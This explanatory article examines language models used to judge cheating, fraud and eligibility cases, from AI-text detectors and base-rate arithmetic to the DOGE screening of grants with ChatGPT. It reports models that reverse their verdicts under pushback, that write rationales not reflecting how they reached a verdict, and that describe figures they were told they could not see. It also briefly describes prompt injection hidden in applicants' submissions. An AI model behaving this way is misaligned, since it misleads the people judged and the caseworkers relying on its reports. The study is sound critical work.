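# Language models as arbiters of misconduct and eligibility

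## What is a language model doing when it helps decide a case?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The writing can be a question, a set of rules or a stack of documents, so people can give a model a case file and get back an answer in ordinary words. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Universities, online platforms, public agencies and employers now use language models to help decide whether someone cheated, broke a rule, committed fraud or qualifies for a grant, a benefit or a job. They also still use older software for this work, often alongside language models, so when a newspaper reports that "an AI" rejected somebody, it matters which program was involved and at what stage.

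A flag is a signal that a case may involve a violation or ineligibility, before anyone has decided whether it does. A finding is the institution's decision that the violation occurred or that the person does not qualify. Software produces flags, but a finding is still the institution's decision, even when it has arranged for flags to become findings automatically.

### One case, from flag to appeal

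The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombuds service for students in England and Wales, publishes short anonymous accounts of complaints. One of them, *AI and academic misconduct*, concerns a student with autism whose university suspected that an essay contained large sections of AI-generated text. Its evidence included a report from an AI-text detector, software that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. The student denied using AI and sent in evidence of planning and notes, but had anxiety and depression and a recent bereavement, and could not attend a hearing. A disciplinary panel considered the written evidence, compared the essay with the student's other work, and found misconduct. The sanction was a mark of zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass. On appeal, the student pointed out that the software had previously flagged another of their essays,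 and that the university had agreed that time that they had not used AI. The university rejected the appeal.

The student then complained to the OIA, which accepted that the panel had examined the essay and had not based its decision only on the detector. But the panel had relied on comparison material that it never showed the student, had not properly considered all of the student's evidence, and had given little reasoning for the finding or the penalty. The OIA told the university to reconsider the case, and the university then found no misconduct.

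Most university cases go through roughly the same stages. The OIA's *The good practice framework* (2018) has a preliminary investigation, a formal stage, an appeal and then outside review. *Student academic misconduct*, from the Australian regulator TEQSA, has seven steps from the first report to the appeal. In both, the student hears the allegation and can respond before anyone decides the case. Some universities also limit how staff can act on a detector's flag. Under the University of Melbourne's staff guidance, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, a high detection score alone is not enough to make an allegation.

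This procedure is needed because a flag alone does not justify a finding of misconduct. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes the series of inferences between the two: the text resembles machine writing, so a machine probably produced it, so this student used the machine, so this student broke the rules. Each inference needs evidence that the previous one did not supply. The last also needs a rule, since the student may have used a grammar tool that the course allowed. A detector can help with the first step or two.

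### Cheating and not qualifying

Benefit claims, grant applications and job applications go through similar stages, but refusing someone as ineligible is a different kind of decision from finding misconduct. US unemployment insurance makes this distinction when someone has been overpaid. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Reports Handbook No. 401* defines an overpayment as money the person was not legally entitled to, and a fraud overpayment as one where the person knowingly misrepresented material facts. According to the National Employment Law Project's *Protecting Workers Caught in the Rush to Recoup* (2015), a notice about an ordinary overpayment should mention the right to ask for a waiver where one exists, while a fraud notice should state the charge and the right to a hearing.

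A misconduct finding implies something about a person's honesty, which a refusal need not do, and it tends to have lasting consequences. Universities may record the offense and count it in later cases, refer a student nurse to a separate process on fitness to practice, or revoke a doctorate years after awarding it. A penalty that delays graduation can also cause an international student to lose a visa.

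The burden of proof also starts with a different party. Someone applying for a benefit usually has to show that they meet the conditions, whereas a university that alleges cheating has to prove it. Similarly, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), a US state agency was to start proceedings to disqualify someone from food benefits once it had enough documentary evidence of an intentional violation. The burden can shift on appeal. Under the University of Surrey's *Regulations for academic misconduct appeals* (2026), the student must show that one of the listed grounds for appeal applies. A student appealing a mistaken finding therefore carries a burden that was the university's at the previous stage.

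The difference in reversibility between misconduct and eligibility decisions is not clear-cut. A refused claimant can often send the missing document or apply again, and the agency can pay the arrears, though this helps only if the claimant could wait for the money. But an applicant wrongly turned down for a job can't get it once it has gone to someone else. Misconduct also doesn't always involve bad intent. Many universities apply strict liability, so a student who forgets that there are notes in their pocket has still committed an exam offense, and the panel considers intent only when it chooses the penalty. Still, a false accusation of cheating is generally harder to undo than a mistaken refusal, so an institution should want stronger evidence for it.

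### The five places a model can sit

A model can enter the sequence at five points. It can sort cases, supply evidence, recommend an outcome, decide, or hear the appeal.

Sorting means going through all the cases and picking out those that deserve attention. It handles the most people, and although it looks like the most harmless role, a sorting tool in effect decides the cases it leaves out. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content within a domain of interest, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. Whatever the classifiers pass over gets no second look at that stage.

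A model that supplies evidence adds something to the file, such as a detector score, a summary or a list of discrepancies between two documents. One that recommends proposes an outcome with reasons, which a person accepts or changes. The boundary between recommending and deciding is not always clear. When Nevada tried out a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, an official quoted in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) said that drafting took two minutes and the referee's check another three to five, for work that used to take hours. It helps that the referee had sat through the hearing, but people are known to tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which is called automation bias, and a signature doesn't show whether the signer reread the transcript. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) describes a similar system at the American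 Arbitration Association, where software drafts awards in documents-only construction disputes and a human arbitrator reviews and finalizes them.

A model decides a case when its output takes effect without anyone approving it first, as when a platform removes a post automatically. Models can also be used in appeals. Nevada's tool, which is also a recommender, reviews the record of an appeal hearing, checks it against state law and produces a ruling that a referee must sign, according to the Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. On online platforms, the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *User Appeals* notes, moderators commonly handle appeals with the same tools and systems as the original review, which keeps the two stages consistent. It also means that an error in the original review has a good chance of going uncorrected.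 The OIA's framework instead asks for appeals to be heard by someone who had no part in the earlier stages.

A model's role in a decision may affect its answer as well as the consequences. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decisions and sorted the models' roles into 17 types, including applying a set of criteria, giving a second opinion after a person has formed a view, and arguing the other side. It also tested different roles on real clinical cases and found that the choice of role could change the model's outputs and the resulting decisions. Medicine was the most common field in the review and the only one in the experiment, so we can only guess how far this carries over to fraud or cheating. Some carryover seems reasonable to expect, because a model that receives a caseworker's suspicion along with the file is answering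 a different question from a model that receives the file alone.

### Which kind of system is it?

People use "AI" for at least four sorts of software in these decisions, and they fail in different ways.

A language model reads the case file and the written rule, then returns a conclusion with reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, works this way. A games forum can write its own policy on posts about cheating and use either model to classify posts under it. The forum can change the rule by editing the policy.

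A trained classifier works from examples instead. Its developers collect thousands of items that people have already sorted into two groups, and the program learns whatever distinguishes them. It doesn't use the written policy, so changing a rule means retraining it. Image classifiers usually work this way, for example by scoring a picture for nudity. Platforms also run a simpler check that compares each upload with a bank of known images. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* discusses Meta's version, called Media Matching Service banks. If staff add an image to a bank by mistake, the system will treat every copy of it as a violation.

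An AI-text detector is also a classifier, but the property it looks for lies outside the text. Nudity is visible in a picture, while whether a machine wrote an essay depends on how the essay was produced. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is to a language model, on the theory that machines write predictable prose. Many people also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or a technical field. Schnell contrasts a text, which can't be questioned, with an oral examination, where the examiner can ask why the student chose an example and follow up on the reply, which produces new evidence about the student.

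Rule-based and statistical fraud systems are the oldest of these tools. A rule-based system compares records to check, for example, whether a Social Security number belongs to the name given, or whether an employer reported wages for a week in which the claimant drew benefits. A statistical score weighs features of a claim by how often they accompanied fraud in the past. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Labor encouraged states to run several such checks as claims come in. Under the department's 2017 guidance, a state may not recover money because of a match, or "hit", until it has verified the match independently, which includes trying to contact the employer and giving the claimant a chance to respond.

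That guidance works because a clerk can look up what a hit refers to. The other systems vary a good deal in this respect.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading a file | Case documents and a written rule | A conclusion with reasons in words | Whether the cited rule and passages exist and fit the case |
| AI-text detector | The finished text | A score or label | Error rates on texts of known origin; drafts, notes or an interview, all from outside the text |
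| Image classifier or matching bank | A picture | A score or match | The picture itself, against the rule |
| Record cross-match | Two sets of records | A hit | The records, the employer, the claimant |
| Statistical fraud score | Features of the claim | A number | Past results, and the weights if the agency discloses them |

Language models do best on this measure, up to a point. When Nevada tested its tool on old appeals, staff could see that it sometimes referred to the wrong state law and missed some of the documents, mistakes that a bare score would have hidden. The agency's director said that both problems had been fixed. But a model's rationale, the written reason it gives for its verdict, may not be what produced the verdict. Chappidi and colleagues noticed that many of the studies in which a model explained a prediction did not evaluate or discuss whether the explanation was faithful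 to the process behind it. Readable reasons also don't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models.

A case file often mixes these kinds of evidence. In another complaint, which the OIA summarized under the same title as the first, the university had a high score from Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism and AI-detection product, and the essay contained references that did not exist. Anyone can verify that a reference is fake, but what that proves is open to dispute. The student said they had recorded sources wrongly, and produced the correct ones along with earlier drafts. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned its reasoning.

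### What a flag is worth

Four quantities matter when judging how often a system's flags are right. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or eligible cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real violations. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. A panel deciding a flagged case needs this last quantity, because it wants to know whether the flag is right.

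Vendors usually advertise a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. The share of flagged essays that are actually machine-written also depends on how common machine-written essays are, so it can change a lot while the software stays the same. For example, suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 10,000 essays.

| | 10% of essays are violations | 1% of essays are violations |
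|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Innocent essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Innocent essays flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900 of 990, or 91% | 90 of 189, or 48% |

In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a violation by 90, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. Odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, a little worse than even. For a weaker detector, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, Schnell calculates a larger swing, from 16% of flags being right when 1% of essays are machine-written to 95% when half of them are.

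Universities in England and Wales normally decide misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether the student more likely than not did it. With the detector in the table, a flag alone does not meet that standard if fewer than about 1.1% of the essays are violations. Above that rate it would, arithmetically, but if 10% of the essays were violations and a panel convicted on flags alone, 90 of the 990 students it punished would be innocent.

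Hardly any institution knows its base rate of violations, only how many students it caught. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints states that the OIA's own data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected. The base rate also depends on which submissions are checked. If a lecturer checks only the three essays that already looked odd, violations are presumably more common among them, so a flag is more likely to be correct than if the university ran every submission through the same software.

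A small false positive rate also adds up over a degree. If each piece of work has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 pieces has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that mistakes a student's style for a machine's is likely to do it again, as the student with autism suspected after a second flag. An average rate of 1% can therefore mean that most students face almost no risk while a few are flagged repeatedly.

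A score of "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, but Schnell notes that it might instead be a percentile, an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. Even a real probability has a base rate built in, perhaps from a test collection that was half human-written and half machine-written, and it will mislead in a class where hardly anyone cheats. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches outcomes, so that verdicts given at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

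Researchers can measure the false positive rate directly by testing detectors on writing that predates the technology. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, where almost any "AI" label must be wrong. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, made very few such errors on their strictest label. When the researchers accepted lower confidence from GPTZero and counted its "mixed" label as AI use, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested a wider range of detectors on academic papers from 2018 to 2022. On the same papers, some detectors had a false positive rate below 1%, while several that rely on word predictability flagged nearly everything.

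## Why do models reach wrong verdicts?

A language model that judges a case takes in an instruction, a rule and a file of documents, and a fault in any of them can change its answer. The answer can also change when nothing is at fault, if someone phrases the question differently or runs the program again.

### From a case file to a yes or no

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses an example based on a real American lawsuit. John, a contractor, is insured against claims arising from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard. Their daughter later gets hurt on it, and the family sues him and wins. John asks his insurer to cover the loss.

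To put this to a model, somebody writes a prompt containing the criterion (the policy covers landscaping), the file (the trampoline, the injury, the lawsuit) and a question such as whether John is covered, yes or no. The software joins these into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Suppose "yes" gets 55% and "no" gets 40%. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses between them and the other tokens. At zero, it picks the most likely token, so the answer is "yes". At higher settings it draws at random, with more likely tokens coming up more often, so the same prompt will sometimes return "no".

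Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. They generate both the reasoning and the verdict by continuing the text so far, so an early misreading of the file can carry through to the end.

The 55% describes the next word. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating it as the chance that the answer is correct.

### When the rule is vague

John's policy doesn't specify whether a trampoline counts as landscaping, so the model's answer depends on which interpretation its training makes likely. A claims officer would also have to choose an interpretation, but would probably notice making the choice. A short prompt, such as the one US officials gave ChatGPT to screen grants, can leave many such choices to the model.

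Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged. GPT-4, a 2023 model, came closest to the human answers. It matched the majority view in 83% of scenarios, but only after the researchers had used the human answers to set its cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, which leaks and ruins the walls. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought it covered the paint damage, but GPT-4 strongly favored coverage.

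Before looking beyond the words of a contract or statute, many judges decide whether the text is ambiguous, meaning that it can reasonably be read in more than one way. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, whether the text was ambiguous in eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The model disagreed with the court in four of them. Eight cases is a very small sample, and the court's answers aren't a perfect standard either, since Scher notes that judges themselves differ on how clear a text must be. The law has no fixed cut-off for ambiguity, so the prompt can't supply one.

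A model's verdict can depend on how the prompt describes the criterion. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models in 2024, to rule on two questions from recent US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action. They gave each model four instructions about how to interpret the Constitution. One told it to follow originalism, the theory that the Constitution means what its words meant to the public when they were adopted, and said little more. Another described originalism at length, stressing that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then rely on precedent and moral reasoning. Both models reversed their answer on abortion between the short description and the long one, but neither did on affirmative action.

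The two models gave the same answer to all eight prompts, but that doesn't show the answers were right, because models can share errors. Models also sometimes disagree. Coan and Surden asked whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers, allowed Colorado's governor to stay in someone's house. The models reached opposite conclusions, depending on whether they took the word "soldier" literally. A model judging a student who used a grammar checker would face a similar choice in interpreting a university rule against "unauthorized assistance."

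According to Harvard Law School, a researcher named Chen ran more than 800,000 queries on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and concluded that the models do not interpret legal texts as people do.

### When the file is thin or wrong

A model has only the file and what it learned in training to go on. If a payslip is missing, nothing in the prompt shows whether the claimant never had one or the agency lost it. If the file contains a mistake, the model has to find the passage that contradicts it, which may be forty pages away.

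Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested this with simulated courts. They gave eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, the case record and excerpts from both sides' arguments for each of 120 US Supreme Court cases. They planted in one side's excerpts a false statement about the history of the case, most often about what the lower court had decided. The record stayed correct, so a model could catch the error by checking the record. The models could open and search the files but had no information about how the real case ended.

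The models adopted the planted error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three of them, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 81 of the 111. This low rate may even be an overestimate, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 adoptions they checked. But these are Supreme Court cases, so a model may have remembered the history instead of checking the record, and it could not rely on memory in that way for a benefit claim.

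Models can also avoid adopting a false statement without pointing out that it is false. With a plain prompt, they explicitly corrected the statement in 9% of rulings. When the prompt stated the judge's duty to evaluate the arguments against the record, this rose to 25%, although the models adopted the error as often as before. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1% to 28%, while two of the smaller models barely changed. An explicit correction helps the person harmed by a false statement, because otherwise the statement stays uncorrected in the file for the next reader.

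Older models did much worse on a harder search. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight (downloadable) models review 165 papers submitted to the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, the latter from late 2024. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract where the results reported 2.25, or a conclusion that reversed the trend in the tables. Each error contradicted something left in the paper. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers, figures and references.

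The models' scores were not much use either. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models, working from the text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. The models showed no bias by institution, since changing the authors' affiliations to prestigious or obscure ones made no difference to the scores or to the errors caught.

Better models probably explain some of the gap between the two studies, but the tasks also differed. The simulated judges had to deal with one false fact in a dispute between two sides, whereas the reviewers had to notice that something was wrong in a long technical paper that nobody was contesting. Most fraud and eligibility files are more like the papers.

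Models also lose information when they summarize files. In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, the same eight recent models wrote reports on 120 UK parliamentary inquiries. The researchers had edited two witness claims in each inquiry so that each carried two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted time window. When a report cited one of these claims, it omitted both limitations 47% of the time. Stating the duty to represent the evidence reduced this to 33%. Human annotators disagreed a lot about what counted as losing a limitation, so the percentages are better for comparing models than as absolute rates. A similar loss could turn a claimant's "about ten hours, most weeks" into "ten hours a week" by the decision stage.

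### Leading questions and pushback

The wording of a question can sway a model's verdict. Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether they agreed that the policyholder was covered, and then whether they agreed that the policyholder was not covered. A model responding to the meaning would judge the claim the same way both times. The share of scenarios that Llama 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, judged covered differed by 46 percentage points between the two wordings.

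Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want. Coan and Surden observed it when they asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to reconsider their constitutional rulings in light of standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could produce. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. They had started from opposite answers to the same question, depending on the method they were using, and they abandoned whichever answer they had. A person who heard only the opposing arguments might also waver.

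Coan and Surden acknowledge that this was a small demonstration on 2024 models, but the problem has persisted since. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers and found that challenging a verdict after the model has given it is a separate way to make the judge fail. Their robustness score accounts for how easily a verdict reverses and the direction in which challenges push it. An institution that tests a model by running each case once won't detect this weakness. It would matter most in an appeal that goes back to the same model, which might reverse its verdict only because somebody objected.

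The documents in a case can also push a model toward a wrong verdict. Xie and colleagues had models act as chairs and decide whether ICLR should accept each of 118 papers, based on the full paper, the rebuttal and four reviews. Three reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, and one was specific and argued for it. The models sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases. The conference's decision isn't necessarily right, so the researchers also had the models judge each paper without any reviews, and they disagreed with the conference 31% of the time. The reviews seem to account for the other 17 points, and this effect persisted when the researchers deleted all the numerical scores.

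Models varied widely in how often they followed the majority. Claude Opus 5 did so 20% of the time, no more than expected from its own reading of the papers, while GLM-5.3 did so 71% of the time, 47 points more than expected. General ability doesn't explain the difference well, since GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index. Telling the chairs to decide independently lowered the overall rate to 28% and removed the excess over the expected rate.

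In the experiment, one model made a recommendation and a second model made the decision. With the plain prompt, the second agreed with the first in 933 of 944 decisions, so a second model that reads the first one's recommendation may add very little checking.

### Wording and order

A neutral question can be worded in many ways, and the wording should not change the answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi ran the best-known test of this in law. Two proponents of using models to interpret contracts had tried five problems with about 20 machine-made paraphrases. Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each problem and, according to Purushothama and colleagues, found that the answers were considerably sensitive to wording across various models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer.

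Purushothama and colleagues used more cases and fewer wordings. They put 138 scenarios to each of 15 models and worded each scenario in nine ways, which included asking for yes or no, asking for no or yes, negating the question, and offering options A and B in either order. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

That number makes the models look worse than they are. Some of the wordings were convoluted, and people also stumble when asked whether they disagree that someone is not covered. But after the researchers set aside the four worst wordings, the models' verdicts were still unanimous across the remaining wordings on only a third of the items. Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond the basic stage, because the researchers wanted to test the argument that reading vast amounts of text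 is enough. GPT-4 did better than most. It gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but under at least seven of the nine in 125.

The same weakness appears in newer tests of models that judge other models' work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that meant the same thing, one telling the model it was an impartial judge and the other asking it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. With two judge models, ten questions and 20 runs per question, the wording changed how often verdicts flipped and, for several questions, which answer won the majority. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark that separates the effect of rewording from a judge's own random variation. Without that separation, a tester can't tell whether a verdict changed because the prompt was edited.

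A model comparing two candidates or two answers may also favor whichever comes first, or second, regardless of quality. Padolsey reports this effect in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, based on tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, in about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in use had severe position bias, even though they gave almost the same answers every time. An employer who ranks job applicants in pairs could easily check for this bias by running every pair in both orders.

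Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, argues that lawyers should use a classifier rather than a language model because consistency is the highest virtue of a judge. The paper reports that a classifier called Arbitrus was perfectly consistent on a smaller version of Choi's test, but Kieffaber and colleagues built Arbitrus, so they have an interest in the result. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still be useless. When asked the plain yes or no question, three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, and one of them always answered "not covered".

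Norman and colleagues make the related complaint that people usually validate these systems by measuring how often the model agrees with a human label, without correcting for chance. If staff labeled 90% of the claims in a test set as valid, a program that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time.

### Running the same case twice

Random variation is easiest to see in a borderline case. Suppose a model returns "violation" in 70% of runs on a particular file. Two runs then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the student's outcome depends partly on which run the university used. Taking the majority of five runs gives "violation" about 84% of the time, which makes the verdict more consistent, but also wrong more often if "violation" is the wrong answer. Repeating the runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct bias, and in the coin-flip experiment a change of wording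 could alter the majority answer.

Newer models vary less between runs. Norman and colleagues found test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means that repeated runs agree perfectly. Longer tasks seem to allow more variation. Xie and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 difficult cases from each of their three tasks, with the same software and prompts. Its overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 higher than the first time with the plain prompt and 0.12 higher with the prompt that stated its duties. Both differences were larger than the one they got from changing the software around the model.

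Changing the model can alter verdicts more than rerunning the same one. Purushothama and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 8B, before and after the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The earlier version judged 80 of the 138 claims covered, and the later one judged none of them covered. Few agencies would use a model that small, but any agency that rents a model through a vendor faces a similar risk. An accuracy test is evidence about one version with one prompt, and the vendor can make it out of date by updating the model.

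In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein examine the published experiments in which lawyers and judges asked models to interpret legal texts. They find that small changes to the model, its settings or its input often produced a result that would have changed the outcome of the case. They compare such experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who made up the questions on the spot.

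### Reasons written to fit the answer

Whether a rationale helps a reviewer catch all these errors depends on how the model produced it. Coan and Surden prompted the models to begin each opinion with a clear yes or no and then write three pages, so the models wrote each argument as a continuation of text that already contained the verdict. Asking for the reasons first avoids this problem, but the stated reasons may still not be what determined the answer.

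In Alharbi's audit, some reviews came from models that had received only the text of the paper, without figures. Their instructions were to write "not assessable" in place of comments on figures. Half of these reviews described the figures anyway.

Alharbi also had Qwen2.5-VL act as an editor, which read the paper and its reviews and wrote an assessment with each decision. The decisions matched those of a rule that accepts any paper with an average score of at least 6, though the written assessments made them look like the result of deliberation. The reviewing models gave nearly everything about 7, so the rule presumably accepts almost every paper.

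*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how a bad legal decision can read like a good one. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates must pass a multiple-choice test and then write a judgment on a set of facts. The models had access to a database of laws and past rulings that human candidates did not have. The official committee marked the models' answers. To pass, a judgment needed 50 points out of 100 and no cardinal errors.

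None of the models passed. They extracted facts quite well. In a separate check on 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate on items such as the date of an appeal, the fee paid or whether the right parties had received notice. The models struggled to apply the law to the facts. They cited irrelevant or nonexistent provisions and got the composition of the panel wrong, and the committee found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem. Yet the committee's judges admitted that the best drafts had looked right at first glance.

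The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same three judgments along with the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
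| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The two graders roughly agreed about style and differed almost entirely on substance. GPT-4o would have passed a judgment that the committee considered fit for disqualification, and its scores for the best and worst papers were only five points apart, while the committee's were 29 apart. This was one exam with three papers and one model grader, and all four models are well out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model would score. But they show that a second model with the answer key can miss what a specialist sees while writing comments that sound just as competent.

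Commentators disagree about how much it matters that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky has fed whole case files to Claude and argues that the opinions it wrote were good enough for judges to use. One could also argue that people rationalize too, and that a reason can be sound whatever produced it, as long as the cited rule exists and fits the facts. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that readers trust a judge's opinion because it normally records the work of getting from the sources to the conclusion, and a model can produce the opinion without that work. A caseworker who checks the stated reasons will find a fake citation, but won't learn from them whether the wording of the prompt or an unsupported remark in the file tipped the verdict.

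### Submissions written for the machine

People with an interest in the outcome may also cause errors deliberately. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone who controls the question keeps rewording it until the model gives the answer they want. An insurer or a landlord could do this and show only the last attempt.

An applicant or a student usually can't choose the question, but they write much of the text that the model reads. The model receives the criterion and the file as one text, so a submission can include instructions to the model on how to decide, perhaps where a human reader wouldn't notice them. Researchers call this prompt injection. Xie and colleagues mention other research that tests how well models resist it when they review papers. People can also influence a model without hidden text, for example by adding more voices on their own side. In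 a smaller version of the peer-review experiment, with four models and 30 papers, the chairs followed a vague majority 28% of the time when it was two reviews against one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one. When the prompt told the chairs to decide independently, the four-to-one figure fell to 37%.

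## What happened when US officials screened grants and contracts with language models?

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. For many of them, a government staffer had pasted a short description of the grant into ChatGPT and asked whether it related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The grantees sued, and the evidence they obtained shows in unusual detail how a language model helped decide which grants to cancel.

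The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Outside experts, agency staff and a council of private citizens normally assess an application before the NEH's chair approves it, and the agency had rarely withdrawn a grant once approved. The staffer worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending. Trump had also ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, as far as the law allowed. Federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what happened next from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and ruled for the grantees.

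### From a spreadsheet to a cancellation

NEH staff first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". In March 2025 two DOGE staffers in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

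Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to the ones that NEH staff had rated not applicable. For each one, he gave ChatGPT the description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by an explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications, the project websites or the notes from the agency's own reviewers.

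Almost every part of this prompt makes a "yes" more likely. The words "at all" mean that any link counts, and without a definition the model can choose what counts as a link. The model also had to give its verdict before its explanation. Fox offered no third answer for a description that was too short or too vague to judge.

Fox then combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in one list, with a yes or no for each grant and a column headed "DEI Rationale". He marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged, according to the exhibit list published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs.

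The list went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. But he could see that some of the rationales were bad, and on April 1 he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the rationale itself showed no DEI component. He also conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

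The termination notices carried McDonald's name, but he didn't write, sign or send them. Fox sent them from an email account outside the agency, and DOGE staff typed in the signature. In the notices, they told grantees that their grants no longer fitted the agency's priorities and that it was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. They didn't mention DEI or a language model, so grantees had no way to find out the real reason and contest it.

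### What the rationales looked like

The best-known example is a grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina for a new heating and cooling system, which Rogelberg (2026) describes in the Fortune article *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*. The other examples here are from McMahon's opinion.

| What the grant paid for | Why ChatGPT connected it to DEI |
|---|---|
| A heating and cooling system for a history museum | Better preservation serves the goal of "greater access to diverse audiences" |
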